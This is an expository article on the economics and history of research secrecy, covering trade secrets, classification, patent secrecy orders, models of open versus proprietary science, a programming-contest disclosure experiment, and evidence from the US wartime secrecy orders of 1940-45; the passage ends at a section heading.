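# Effects of Secrecy on Research Productivity in Classified and Proprietary Science

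## Kinds of research secrecy and how their costs are measured

Research secrecy means keeping a research result from people who could use it. Companies do it to protect profits, and governments do it to protect weapons and codes. Academic scientists do it too, usually for a few months or years, to stay ahead of other academics. The secret-holder is the person, firm or state that withholds the result.

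Secrecy stops rivals from copying research, but it also stops outsiders from correcting it, extending it, or telling the holder that someone tried the same thing years ago and failed. It therefore slows rivals and may also slow the holder. To find out which it slows more, economists and historians have gathered evidence from wartime patents, gene databases, corporate laboratories, Soviet closed cities and the history of cryptography. AI companies now face the same question when they decide how much of their research to keep secret.

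### Who keeps the secret, and from whom

The usual kind of secrecy in business is the trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any commercial or technical information, from a formula to software, qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The protection is limited, because rivals may lawfully take a product apart to see how it works or arrive at the same idea on their own. They may not steal the secret, bribe someone for it or get an employee to break a promise of silence.

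Classification is the government's form of research secrecy. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), authorized officials may classify information that the US government owns, produces or controls if they can describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) depends on how serious that damage would be. Officials may classify scientific and technological information, but not basic research that has no clear relation to national security. Classification keeps research from foreign rivals, but also from nearly every domestic scientist who might have helped.

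A secrecy order lets the US government keep a private inventor's work secret. When a defense agency tells the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) that granting a patent would harm national security, the commissioner for patents orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022) explains that the order covers the invention in any form, so the inventor cannot describe it in a journal either. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it a year at a time. The inventor may petition to have it lifted and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Some orders let the inventor file for patents in certain allied countries. The most general type forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes this rule. The government wants the secrecy and the inventor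 bears much of the cost, so the "holder" of the secret is two parties with different interests.

Academic secrecy tends to be partial. A scientist can publish a finding but share the gene sequences or mouse strain needed for the next experiment only with those who pay or sign an agreement. A scientist can also publish everything but delay publication to file for a patent first or get a second paper out of the data.

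All of these keep knowledge from outsiders, whereas compartmentalization divides it within an organization so that each person sees only what the job requires. Under the executive order, a reader of a classified document needs both a security clearance and a "need-to-know", and special access programs restrict access further. Liebeskind (1997), in *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, sorts firms' methods into rules, pay schemes and the physical or organizational isolation of staff, and concludes that keeping secrets this way is difficult and costly. Harrison (2024), in *Office Confidential*, draws the same distinction between secrets that employees keep from the public and secrets that they keep from coworkers. A secrecy order can impose both kinds of secrecy, because it bars an inventor from telling even fellow employees who did not already know of the invention, unless the order permits it.

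### Three flows of knowledge

Secrecy can change three flows of knowledge: the outflow from the holder to rivals and everyone else, the inflow from outside, and the internal flow among the holder's own staff. Arguments for secrecy are nearly always about the outflow, but the holder's own losses come mostly from changes to the inflow and internal flow.

The outflow of knowledge from a firm and the inflow to it need not move together, since a firm can publish nothing and still read every journal. In *R&D Cooperation and Spillovers*, Cassiman and Veugelers used a survey of Belgian manufacturers to measure the inflow by how important public information was to a firm's innovation, and the outflow by how well the firm's own protection worked. They found that the inflow was the main influence on whether firms cooperated with research institutes, while protection mattered more for cooperation with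 suppliers and customers. In a later model by Cassiman, Pérez-Castrillo and Veugelers (2000), in *Endogenizing Know-How Flows Through the Nature of R&D Investments*, a firm spends on protection to reduce the outflow and must do basic research of its own before it can use the inflow.

The inflow and outflow of knowledge are still linked, because some of the outside research a company uses builds on work the company published. In 1986 two IBM researchers, Müller and Bednorz, published their discovery of a material that becomes a superconductor (it carries current without resistance) at an unusually high temperature. Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, counts sixteen IBM patents that cite their paper, worth an estimated $146 million to the company. Another 563 IBM patents, worth an estimated $1.9 billion, cite outside research that built on the paper. IBM would presumably have had some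 of those 563 anyway. But if it had kept the discovery secret, a study of the outflow would have measured what other laboratories lost and missed IBM's own loss.

A result about one flow of knowledge cannot be assumed to hold for another. If a study finds that outsiders built less on secret inventions than on open ones, that is evidence about the outflow from the holder. It does not show whether the holder would have used what the outsiders failed to build, or whether engineers elsewhere in the holder's own organization could get access to the invention.

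It also leaves open whether the secret-holder is worse off. For example, a firm might find a cheaper way to make batteries and keep it secret, preventing five other firms from improving on the method. Society loses five inventions, but if the secret-holder had no use for them, it loses nothing and gains by facing five weaker competitors. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) argues that when information is restricted, a firm loses access to its rivals' work today, but the rivals also lose access to the firm's work, which prevents competing inventions later. An established firm living on past research may therefore benefit overall.

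The test for society is different. According to the legal literature as summarized in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), disclosure saves others from duplicating work and helps follow-on innovation (later research or products that build on an earlier result), so trade secrecy is worthwhile only where disclosure would prevent innovators from recovering investments that others could copy. Based on a laboratory game in which players search for discoveries, *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) suggests that hiding the very existence of a discovery can also lower other people's motivation to explore. The holder would then have fewer competitors, but also fewer people whose findings it might borrow.

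### What researchers count

Researchers cannot count ideas directly, so they count evidence of them, most often citations. If later patents or papers cite an invention less than they cite similar ones, something seems to have held back later work that builds on it.

Patent citations are an imprecise measure of how much inventors learned from earlier work. Gross notes that US patent examiners seem to have supplied most citations until 1992, so a citation in older data shows that two inventions are similar, but not that the later inventor learned from the earlier one. Patents also collect citations only after they become public, so a patent kept secret for four years will have fewer by any given date, even if secrecy did no other harm. A careful study has to compare patents that became public at the same time.

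Counting only direct citations also understates what companies gain from publishing their research. Shvadron found that, of the scientific papers US public companies published between 1990 and 2012, only 7% were cited by the same company's patents. Another 33% were cited by outside research that the company's patents then cited.

A second approach tracks the spread of new words that name inventions, so it does not depend on citation habits. Gross collected 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of US patents from the early 1940s and traced them through later patents and Google's scanned books. The method detects only ideas that get a new name, and errors in scanning old documents can make a word seem older than it is. "Radar" first appears in the title of a 1942 patent, but scanning errors put the word in the text of nineteenth-century patents for washing machines and cigar bundlers.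 Gross therefore looked for first uses only in titles.

Products are a more direct measure of what people care about. For chemicals, Gross searched five editions of Du Pont's catalog for terms from secret and open patents. This method works for inventions that customers can order, but not for new ways of making old products. A product's absence from the catalog also does not prove that buyers went without, since another firm may have sold a substitute.

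Counts of the holder's own patents and publications have a worse defect, because secrecy lowers them by definition. A laboratory that stops publishing may be doing more research than ever, and a firm that stops patenting may have stopped inventing or may be keeping its inventions as trade secrets. Spending on research and development (R&D) avoids that problem, but it measures effort rather than results. Secrecy can even increase spending if it leads two firms to pay for the same discovery.

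Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital, is the closest measure of whom secrecy slows down. But it also responds to everything else that happens to a firm, often years later. It can also mislead because statisticians usually measure a firm's output by its sales, so a firm whose secret lets it charge higher prices will look more productive even if it has made no further discoveries.

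There is no standard measure of the internal flow of information, so researchers rely on interviews and surveys. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024), for example, describes the social divide between employees who must keep a secret and colleagues who need not. This divide is harmful, but how much it delays research is a separate question.

### Hidden work and selected work

Better measures would not remove the two main obstacles, which come from the secrets themselves. The first is that researchers can mostly study only secrets that have ended, because a government opened its archives or a court case revealed them. For US secrecy orders in the Second World War, Gross searched the records of the agencies that had advised the patent office and identified 8,475 of roughly 11,200 secret applications. Some of the rest are probably counted as "open" patents in the comparison group,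 which makes the two groups look more alike than they are and so understates the effect of secrecy. That problem is fairly minor compared with secrets that never come out, which may be the ones that mattered most. Two wartime applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

The other obstacle is selection. Holders keep secret the results they think are important, and important results attract more follow-on work whether or not they are secret.

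A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a comparison. A laboratory has ten important results, each of which would lead to ten later inventions over five years if published, and ten minor results, each of which would lead to five. The laboratory publishes the minor results and keeps the important ones secret, which halves the number of inventions that follow from the secret results. An outsider who compares the two groups five years later finds five later inventions per result in both and reports that secrecy did no harm, although it prevented fifty inventions.

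Gross found that wartime patents under secrecy orders eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent from the same technical class and year. It is more likely that reviewers were good at picking out important inventions than that secrecy helped follow-on work.

Secret and patented inventions differ in type as well as importance. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, point out that outsiders can see a new process less easily than a new product, which makes secrecy more attractive for processes. A comparison of secret and patented inventions is therefore partly a comparison of processes and products. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as a patent's class, year or length, but not for what the reviewer or manager knew and never wrote down.

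### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Researchers can avoid selection bias by studying cases where secrecy changed for reasons unrelated to the merits of the particular result. Economists call such a case a natural experiment. A change in trade secrets law can provide one, as can a mass release, such as when the US government lifted nearly all its wartime secrecy orders on patents at once in late 1945.

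The standard method for studying these events is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the event affected with the change in a similar group it did not affect. Suppose a court makes the hypothetical laboratory from the earlier example publish the ten important results after five years. Suppose also that the whole field is booming by then, so every result leads to two more later inventions than it otherwise would.

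| Later inventions per result | Five years before the ruling | Five years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important results (secret, then released) | 5 | 12 | +7 |
| Minor results (open throughout) | 5 | 7 | +2 |

Comparing the groups before the ruling gives an effect of zero, which repeats the selection error. Comparing the important results before and after the ruling gives seven, which wrongly includes the gain from the boom. Subtracting one group's change from the other's gives the true effect, 7 − 2 = 5. This works even if the groups differ in importance, as long as they would have moved in parallel without the ruling, with both gaining the same two inventions.

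No one can directly observe whether the secret and open groups would have changed alike without secrecy, and most disputes about these studies concern that assumption. If the boom had favored important results, the method would have wrongly attributed part of the difference to secrecy. Researchers therefore check whether the groups followed similar trends before the event and look for a placebo group, which resembles the secret one but was never secret. Gross had a good one in the patents that officials reviewed for secrecy and then cleared. If those showed the same pattern as the secret patents, the cause would be the sensitive subject matter, not the secrecy.

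The method can also mislead when inventors switch topics, a problem that matters particularly for research. Inventors who rush to a newly released result may leave a topic in the comparison group, in which case the method counts each of them twice, as a gain for the released topic and a loss for the comparison group. The study then correctly shows that secrecy steered people away from a topic, but exaggerates how much invention it prevented overall.

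Where there is no sudden event, a researcher can look for nearly random variation. Shvadron wanted to know what firms gain when outsiders build on their papers, but promising findings attract both outside interest and more money from the firm. To separate the two, Shvadron used the largely random grouping of papers into journal issues. Before readers moved online, a paper that happened to appear beside the work of a famous scientist drew more attention and citations. Firms whose papers got more follow-on research through this chance placement went on to invest more in science and kept more of their researchers.

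That design is unusual because it lets researchers study what the holder of a result gets back from outsiders. Mass releases and changes in the law mostly let them study the outflow, meaning what outsiders do with a result once they can get it. Researchers seldom find a comparable event for studying the holder's side, because a laboratory that never published has no record of the help it would have received.

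## Open science and proprietary research as competing institutions

Researchers disclose results even though doing so helps their rivals. Economists explain this by distinguishing two systems of research, each with its own rules. In open science, researchers publish promptly and earn credit for being first, while in proprietary research, an owner keeps the results secret or patents them, and profits from them. The two systems compete for scientists and money, but each depends on the other.

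### Credit for being first

In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton described the norms that academic scientists expect one another to follow. They should judge a claim by its evidence and not by who made it, put the search for truth before personal gain, and subject every claim to criticism. They should also treat discoveries as common property, which makes the criticism possible because others cannot check a result that its discoverer keeps hidden.

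Merton later studied the priority rule, under which the scientist who first makes a discovery public gets the credit and anyone who announces it later gets little or none. The rule gives ambitious scientists a selfish reason to publish. In the early 1770s, Henry Cavendish worked out how electric force weakens with distance but did not publish the result. The law is now named after Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who published it in 1785.

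The priority rule rewards scientists for publishing finished results but not for sharing unfinished work, which may help a competitor finish first. Academics do withhold data and materials from one another.

### Who pays for knowledge

Priority explains why scientists publish, but not who pays for their research. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a firm that pays for basic research will probably capture only a small part of the benefit, because nobody can predict which later inventions the research will make possible. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, put the problem more generally. Knowledge is costly to produce, but once it exists, others can use it at almost no extra cost. Letting them use it freely is then efficient, but the prospect of free use discourages anyone from paying for the research. Knowledge is also hard to sell,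 because buyers cannot judge an idea without seeing it and have no need to pay once they have.

Secrecy can give a company a reason to do research it would otherwise skip. In a hypothetical industry of five firms, one firm could spend $10 million to develop a process that would save each firm $12 million. If rivals could copy the process at once, competition would pass the savings on to customers and the firm would not recover its $10 million, so it would not do the research. If it could keep the process secret, it would save $12 million and go ahead. The other four firms would miss out on $48 million of savings, but society would still be $2 million better off than without the process. A government that paid for the research and published it would produce $60 million of savings for the same $10 million, but it would have to know that the project was worth funding, and the firm is more likely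 to know that.

Nelson and Arrow's argument became the standard case for public funding of basic research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson concludes that most of the argument has held up, except that inventors can and do patent some basic results. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) point out in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* that the argument explains why basic research needs a subsidy, but not why the money should go to universities instead of companies.

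### Two communities with the same methods

Partha Dasgupta and Paul David asked what separates science from technology. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David 1985) describes scientists as adding to a public stock of knowledge and technologists as seeking the income that discoveries bring to their owners. *Toward a New Economics of Science* (Dasgupta and David 1994) develops this distinction into a theory of two institutions. A chemist may run the same experiment with the same equipment in a university and in a company, but the two settings differ in the purpose of the work, the rules about disclosure and how the chemist is rewarded.

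Their explanation of the priority rule starts from a problem funders face. A funder cannot tell how hard or how well a scientist is working, so it makes sense to pay for results. But the funder usually cannot judge the results either and needs other experts to check them, which requires publication. It also makes sense to reward only the first discoverer, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little. The priority rule therefore rewards the first scientist to publish a discovery, which lets scientists gain a private asset, their reputation, by giving up exclusive possession of what they found.

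Rewarding only the first scientist to make a discovery may leave a good scientist who comes second with nothing to live on. Universities deal with this by paying a fixed salary, largely for teaching, and rewarding discoveries with promotion and prestige. Companies can rely on profit instead, which works best when research soon leads to a product that the company can stop others from copying.

Open science and proprietary research each supply things the other cannot easily produce. Companies draw on published findings and hire graduates whose abilities are already known through their professors and publications. Industry gives universities instruments, problems to study and a share of the wealth that new products create. Companies would soon run short of new public knowledge and trained recruits if every scientist moved to proprietary research, but with everyone in open science, few would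 do the unglamorous work of turning findings into products.

The balance between open science and proprietary research is not guaranteed to last. A company that hires away a professor, or buys exclusive rights to a university's findings, gets the whole benefit but bears only a small part of the damage to the public stock of knowledge. Dasgupta and David therefore thought open science would always need public subsidies. Because each company bears so little of the damage, there is also reason to expect secrecy to harm an industry more than it harms any one company that keeps secrets.

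Real organizations are less distinct than the theory suggests. Companies did more than 22% of US basic research from 1993 to 1997, according to a National Science Foundation survey cited by Aghion and colleagues. Some companies also publish. Gans, Murray and Stern's *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* models how firms and their scientists bargain over whether to keep a result secret, patent it, publish it, or both patent and publish it.

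### When an idea should move from a university to a firm

Aghion and colleagues show that universities can be the better place for early research even if patents protect every idea perfectly. Their result depends on who chooses the work, not on spillovers. A university lets its scientists choose, while a company directs them toward whatever it expects to be most profitable.

In the model, an idea must pass through a series of stages before it becomes a product. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative approach, which does not help develop the product. The scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α. A scientist who has to follow the approach they like less suffers a disutility of z, so if a university pays R, a company must pay R + (1 − α)z to make up for that risk.

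Now let W be the value of completing the current stage. The expected returns from hiring one scientist are:

- in a company: pW − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university: αpW − R

A company does better than a university at a given stage of research if pW is greater than z, where p is the chance of success, W is the value of success, and z is the extra pay scientists require to give up choosing their own projects. W grows as the product gets closer, so research should start in a university and move to a company later, never the reverse. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that will be worth $10 billion if it passes ten stages. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter and everyone should work on the drug. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the other nine, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million. It may then be better to hire academics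 at $100,000 than company scientists at $200,000, even though some of the academics will work on something else.

A company that acquires an idea too early may put too few people on it. In one worked example with eight stages, the best policy keeps the first three stages in a university, and the product succeeds with probability 0.078. If a company takes over after the first stage, the probability falls to 0.044. The company hires about two scientists for the second stage, which gives that stage a 20% chance of success, compared with 50% in a university. The example exaggerates this gap by setting academic wages at zero, which lets the university hire without limit. Real differences in pay are smaller. Scott Stern's comparison of competing job offers to new biology PhDs, which Aghion and colleagues cite, suggests that scientists give up roughly 20–30% of salary for research freedom or permission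 to publish.

The loss is larger if the alternative approach sometimes opens a new line of research. The new line begins many stages from any product, so a profit-seeking owner ignores it because it is not worth pursuing at company wages. Academics would have explored some of these lines. The company narrows the research because doing so is profitable, and most of what it gives up would have benefited other people.

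Companies can try to imitate academic freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own projects. But an employer can withdraw that freedom when a deadline approaches, so its promise is less credible than a university's.

### Whether openness can last

In that model, academics publish automatically. In *Disclosure or secrecy?* (Mukherjee and Stern, 2009), each generation of researchers can draw on what the previous one disclosed, then chooses whether to disclose its own results. The payoff from disclosure depends partly on whether later researchers use the work, while the payoff from secrecy is the same whatever they do.

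Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret result earns its discoverer 10, while a published result earns 14 if later researchers build on it and 4 if they ignore it. Researchers will publish if they expect others to use their work and choose secrecy if they don't. Either practice can sustain itself, because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. If a company then offers 15 for secrecy, open science collapses whatever researchers expect of one another, because secrecy now earns more than even a published result that others use. Open science is also threatened when earlier work is difficult or expensive to access, because researchers have less reason to publish if others cannot easily use their results.

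Mukherjee and Stern find that when a field could sustain either openness or secrecy, openness is better for society. Such a field can still be stuck in secrecy. One laboratory that starts publishing does not solve the problem, because it is worse off at first and gains only if others publish too.

Researchers can also disclose some results and hide others. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antic and Pei, 2026) models people who pass evidence to successors and benefit when those successors take more action. As messages become more reliable, people pass on less, until they conceal everything except the most favorable evidence. The model is not specifically about science, but it suggests why an open literature may still lack reports of failed experiments that would save others time.

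### When rivals gain by talking

Direct competitors sometimes exchange ideas without a norm or subsidy to encourage them. Jeremy Stein, who co-developed the model of academic freedom, also modeled when this is in their interest. In this second model, two firms take turns improving on an idea that lowers production costs. A firm can find the next improvement only if its rival has truthfully disclosed the last one, and it then succeeds with probability p. Each improvement saves a fraction b of what the previous one saved. The firms compete for a share θ of their customers, and each faces no competition for the rest of its own.

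Suppose p is 0.5, b is 0.95, and one firm has just found an improvement worth $1 million across all its customers. If it tells its rival, it loses its advantage with the customers they compete for. If those are a tenth of its customers, telling the rival costs it $100,000. But telling also keeps the conversation going, and the expected value of the later improvements is about $905,000. The firm keeps the 90% that comes from its captive customers, or about $814,000, so it should talk. If the firms compete for half their customers, it would give up $500,000 to gain about $452,000, so it should stay silent. In general, talking pays if p × b is at least θ.

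In this model, secrecy slows the firm that practices it, because the firm loses improvements that it could have used itself. This result depends on the rival's ideas coming only in reply to the firm's own. If they would have come anyway, each firm would do better to mislead the other and keep listening, and honest exchange would break down. The model also assumes that a firm cannot take the next step alone. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers can often get the reply from its own staff, so it loses less from silence than a small firm does.

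The most valuable ideas also spread the least. After the two firms finish talking, one of them may consider telling a third firm, which would receive all the accumulated improvements at once. If p and b are as before and neighboring firms compete for a tenth of customers, the firm will share a bundle of six improvements but not seven. Outsiders who hear plenty of talk in an industry may therefore be hearing mostly the less developed ideas.

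*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) lists historical cases in which inventors shared unfinished ideas and techniques with one another, including improvements to blast furnaces and to the steam engines that pumped water out of Cornish mines.

### An experiment with open and closed contests

Boudreau and Lakhani also tested disclosure directly. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, to write software that would quickly and accurately identify the gene segments that make up a DNA sequence. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem. They randomly divided the programmers into three groups of nearly equal size and skill and gave them two weeks to write the software.

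In the closed group, programmers could see one another's scores but not their code until the contest ended. In the open group, anyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. A mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Each group competed for $1,000 a week. The closed group's money went to the five best programs. In the open group, half went to the five best and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

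| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort. Fewer people took part in the open group, and those who did submitted less than half as many programs each as participants in the closed group. They reported working an average of 10 hours, compared with 14 in the closed group. But they made heavy use of one another's work. 30 of the 33 participants read other people's code, and they looked at an average of 34 programs each. The open group's best program was much better than the closed group's, although its median score was slightly lower.

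Boudreau and Lakhani call this a trade-off between incentives and reuse, and warn against assuming that openness will generally produce better results. Each arrangement had only one trial, so a single excellent programmer could have decided which group had the best score. The problem also suited copying, since a computer graded every program and small changes could improve the score. Smaller prizes may explain some of the drop in effort, because first place in the open group paid $250 a week instead of $500. The mixed group's results fall between those of the other two groups on nearly every measure, though not the median, which makes it less likely that the main pattern arose by chance.

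The experiment compares groups in which everyone had to follow the same rule, so no programmer could read everyone else's code while hiding their own, as a secretive company in an open field can. The results therefore show what a whole field may gain or lose from openness, but not whether one member would gain by keeping secrets.

The results also support a second argument for secrecy, that it keeps people from all copying the same early success. Programmers in the open group converged on a few promising ideas and tried 30% fewer approaches overall. This worked well because those ideas were good, but in other fields the early leader may be a dead end. Boudreau and Lakhani give the example of aircraft landing gear, where designers pursued at least four approaches in parallel before settling on retractable wheels. If they had all copied the first one that worked, they might have stopped looking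 too soon.

Independent search wastes some effort, since many people in the closed group spent their time on approaches that the open group would have recognized as poor. It does not require permanent secrecy, because teams can work separately and publish when they finish, as academic rivals often do. Everyone can then build on the best approach.

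## Government secrecy orders on patents

Between 1940 and 1945 the US government imposed secrecy on about 11,200 inventions, and on a single day in November 1945 it released nearly all those that were still secret. This episode provides some of the best evidence on what happens to an invention when outsiders cannot learn of it. Unusually, the inventors had not chosen secrecy. They had applied for patents, which would have made their inventions public.

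### The wartime program

Congress passed the wartime law on July 1, 1940, well before the United States entered the war, and modeled it on a program from the First World War. Gross used agency archives to reconstruct how the review process worked. An application went first to one of the patent office's 65 examining divisions, where the head examiner forwarded it if it seemed related to national defense. Staff from four agencies then reviewed it: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which contracted with firms and universities for wartime research. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the patent office issued a secrecy order and stopped examining the application.

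An inventor placed under a secrecy order received a form letter and had no right of appeal. Anyone who disclosed the invention risked a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent. Inventors could offer the invention to the government, but could claim compensation only if they eventually got a patent. A single agency could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Getting their agreement could take two to six months, and officials preferred to be cautious.

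Overall, the office made about one application in 25 secret, but orders covered 61% of radar patents and 62% of patents for synthetic resins and rubber in the peak year for each field. The orders also put some firms' foreign patent rights at risk. National Cash Register stood to lose patent rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which the American order forbade.

On August 30, 1945, the patent commissioner met the agencies to plan the end of the program. Some officials who had run it worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work and slow technical progress. The agencies had 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret, and on November 30 the commissioner lifted the orders on all others. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

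### The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

The wartime power was due to expire when the national emergency officially ended. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that the coming peace treaty with Japan would have automatically opened the patents still under secrecy orders. Congress therefore passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which extended the power into peacetime. The penalties stayed the same, but the act introduced today's one-year renewable terms and right of appeal.

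These protections are weaker than they sound. An inventor may not know what the agency objected to, because the current list of sensitive subjects is classified. The 1971 list, which is public, includes solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can sue for compensation, but Nestor cites a 1980 House report that called this right "more illusory than real". Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Few inventors contest their orders. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) projects about twenty petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order, and five to lift one.

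The latest official figures, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The patent office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the new orders, and none were imposed on private inventors. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen 2026), a patent attorney's video, gives a more recent total of 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Most orders today cover work that the government did or paid for. Many wartime orders were imposed on firms with no government research contract, so their experience is a poor guide to the current program's effects, though a better guide to what would happen if the program grew. It could grow, since in 2012 the patent office asked for comments on using secrecy orders to protect economically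 important inventions. Firms and lobbying groups objected that this would discourage research or drive it out of the patent system.

### Comparing long and short secrecy

Wartime reviewers had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would have been misleading. Gross instead used the secrecy orders' common end date to compare inventions kept secret for different lengths of time. An invention filed in 1940 could remain secret for five years, but one filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months, because of when the war ended. Secrecy delayed patents by about two and a half years for applications filed in 1940, by less than a year for those filed in 1943, and hardly at all by 1945.

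Of the secret applications that Gross identified, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. For each filing year, the study compares secret patents with open patents in the same technical class, adjusting for grant year. It then uses a form of difference-in-differences to test whether the gap changed as secrecy became shorter. The method would fail if reviewers had become more selective during the war, because later secret patents would be better as well as less delayed. But reviewers approved a slightly larger share of cases as the war went on, and the length of secret patents, which tends to predict later citations, remained stable.

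Across all patents, the length of secrecy had no detectable effect on whether a patent was later cited. When Gross separated OSRD's contractors from everyone else, an effect appeared only among the non-contractors. Their secret patents from 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than comparable open patents, but the gap closed and then reversed for later filings. After adjustment, their secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940 and received about 1.65 times as many citations.

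The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its exact size is less certain. An effect found in only one subgroup deserves some suspicion, though there was a good reason for the split here, since contractors could ask permission to share their inventions. Patents that reviewers examined and cleared did not show the pattern, and the effect remained after adjusting for patent length, number of inventors and the owner's earlier patenting. By a standard test, hidden differences between the patents would have to matter at least as much as the recorded ones to account for it.

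The missing citations would have come from other owners' patents, mainly those of firms. Secrecy therefore led outsiders to build less on an invention, but citations from the owner's own later patents showed no comparable drop. A moderate drop would have been hard to detect, however, because the average patent in the data received 4.6 citations, only about 0.3 of them from its owner.

### The lost generation

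Secrecy orders that ended in 1945 affected citations for decades afterwards. People may have forgotten the secret inventions for good, or they may have taken them up after the war but never made the improvements that would otherwise have come in the 1940s. To test these explanations, Gross sorted the citations by the date of the later invention. Patents with shorter secrecy were more likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Inventors had apparently taken up the old ideas again, but a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions was missing.

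The patent office did not print citations on patents until February 1947, so the citation data omit many wartime follow-on inventions. This probably makes secrecy look less harmful than it was, because most of the missing inventions built on open patents. Gross's count of new words from patent titles avoids this problem. Among non-contractors, words from secret patents filed in 1940 caught on less than words from open patents, while words from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 caught on more. Fewer than 100 of the new word stems came from secret patents, so this evidence is weak by itself, but it agrees with the citation results.

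Neither measure captures unpatented improvements or shows how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross takes this as a hint that the total loss may have been limited, but there was no good comparison group to test this.

### Products and public knowledge

Secrecy also seems to have delayed products. Du Pont was the largest American chemical manufacturer and had the most secrecy orders. Gross searched its catalogs for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents, including other companies' patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Du Pont may have been holding back its own products or unable to license or buy other companies'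 inventions. However, there were fewer than 100 terms from secret patents across all fields, so 10% of the chemical ones would be only a handful.

The orders appear to have kept technology out of public view. Starting in 1945, when the orders ended, words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Words from patents that reviewers had cleared showed no similar increase in books. Other wartime controls ended or loosened at about the same time, so the end of the orders may not explain the whole increase. Published texts also cannot show what foreign spies learned.

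### Firms that left the field

To measure how secrecy orders affected the firms that received them, Gross calculated the share of each firm's wartime applications in each field that had become secret. He then tested whether firms with a higher share were less likely to patent in that field after the war, relative to their own record in the early 1930s. The table shows the estimated change in the chance of filing any patent in the field as the secret share rises from zero to 100%. For a firm with half its applications under orders, the estimated change would be half as large.

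| Change in percentage points | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Firms without OSRD contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| OSRD contractors | +12* | +9* | +3* |
| Firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| Firms with 20 or more prewar patents | −22* | −18* | −18* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Firms without a government customer left the affected fields, and small firms left at the highest rate. Some stopped patenting altogether, especially those whose prewar patents were all in one field. The effects were still visible in the late 1950s, long after the wartime orders had ended. Firms may have found it costly to return once they had moved staff and equipment to other work, or the 1951 act may have led them to expect more orders.

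The table may exaggerate the damage to small firms. Every firm in the comparison had at least one secrecy order, so a firm with a single wartime application in the field has a secret share of 100%, while a firm with twenty applications and one order has a share of 5%. A high share therefore partly reflects low patenting during the war, and such a firm might have patented little afterwards anyway. Firms as a whole showed no significant decline before the war, but the estimate for small firms was already down 27 points in 1935–39, although it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

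The firms might also have kept inventing but held their inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks they probably cut research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more among large firms, which earlier work found more responsive to changes in trade secrets law. The inference is reasonable but indirect. A small firm that had just learned that a patent application could bring a secrecy order had an obvious reason to stop applying.

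A secrecy order also withheld the patent and could prevent the inventor from selling the product, whereas a company that chooses to keep a manufacturing process secret can still use it and sell what it makes. The small firms lost the profits from their inventions as well as the chance to discuss them, and the data cannot separate the effects of the two losses. Their departure from the field is good evidence about forced secrecy, but it probably overstates the harm that voluntary secrecy does to a firm.

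### Secrecy orders in peacetime

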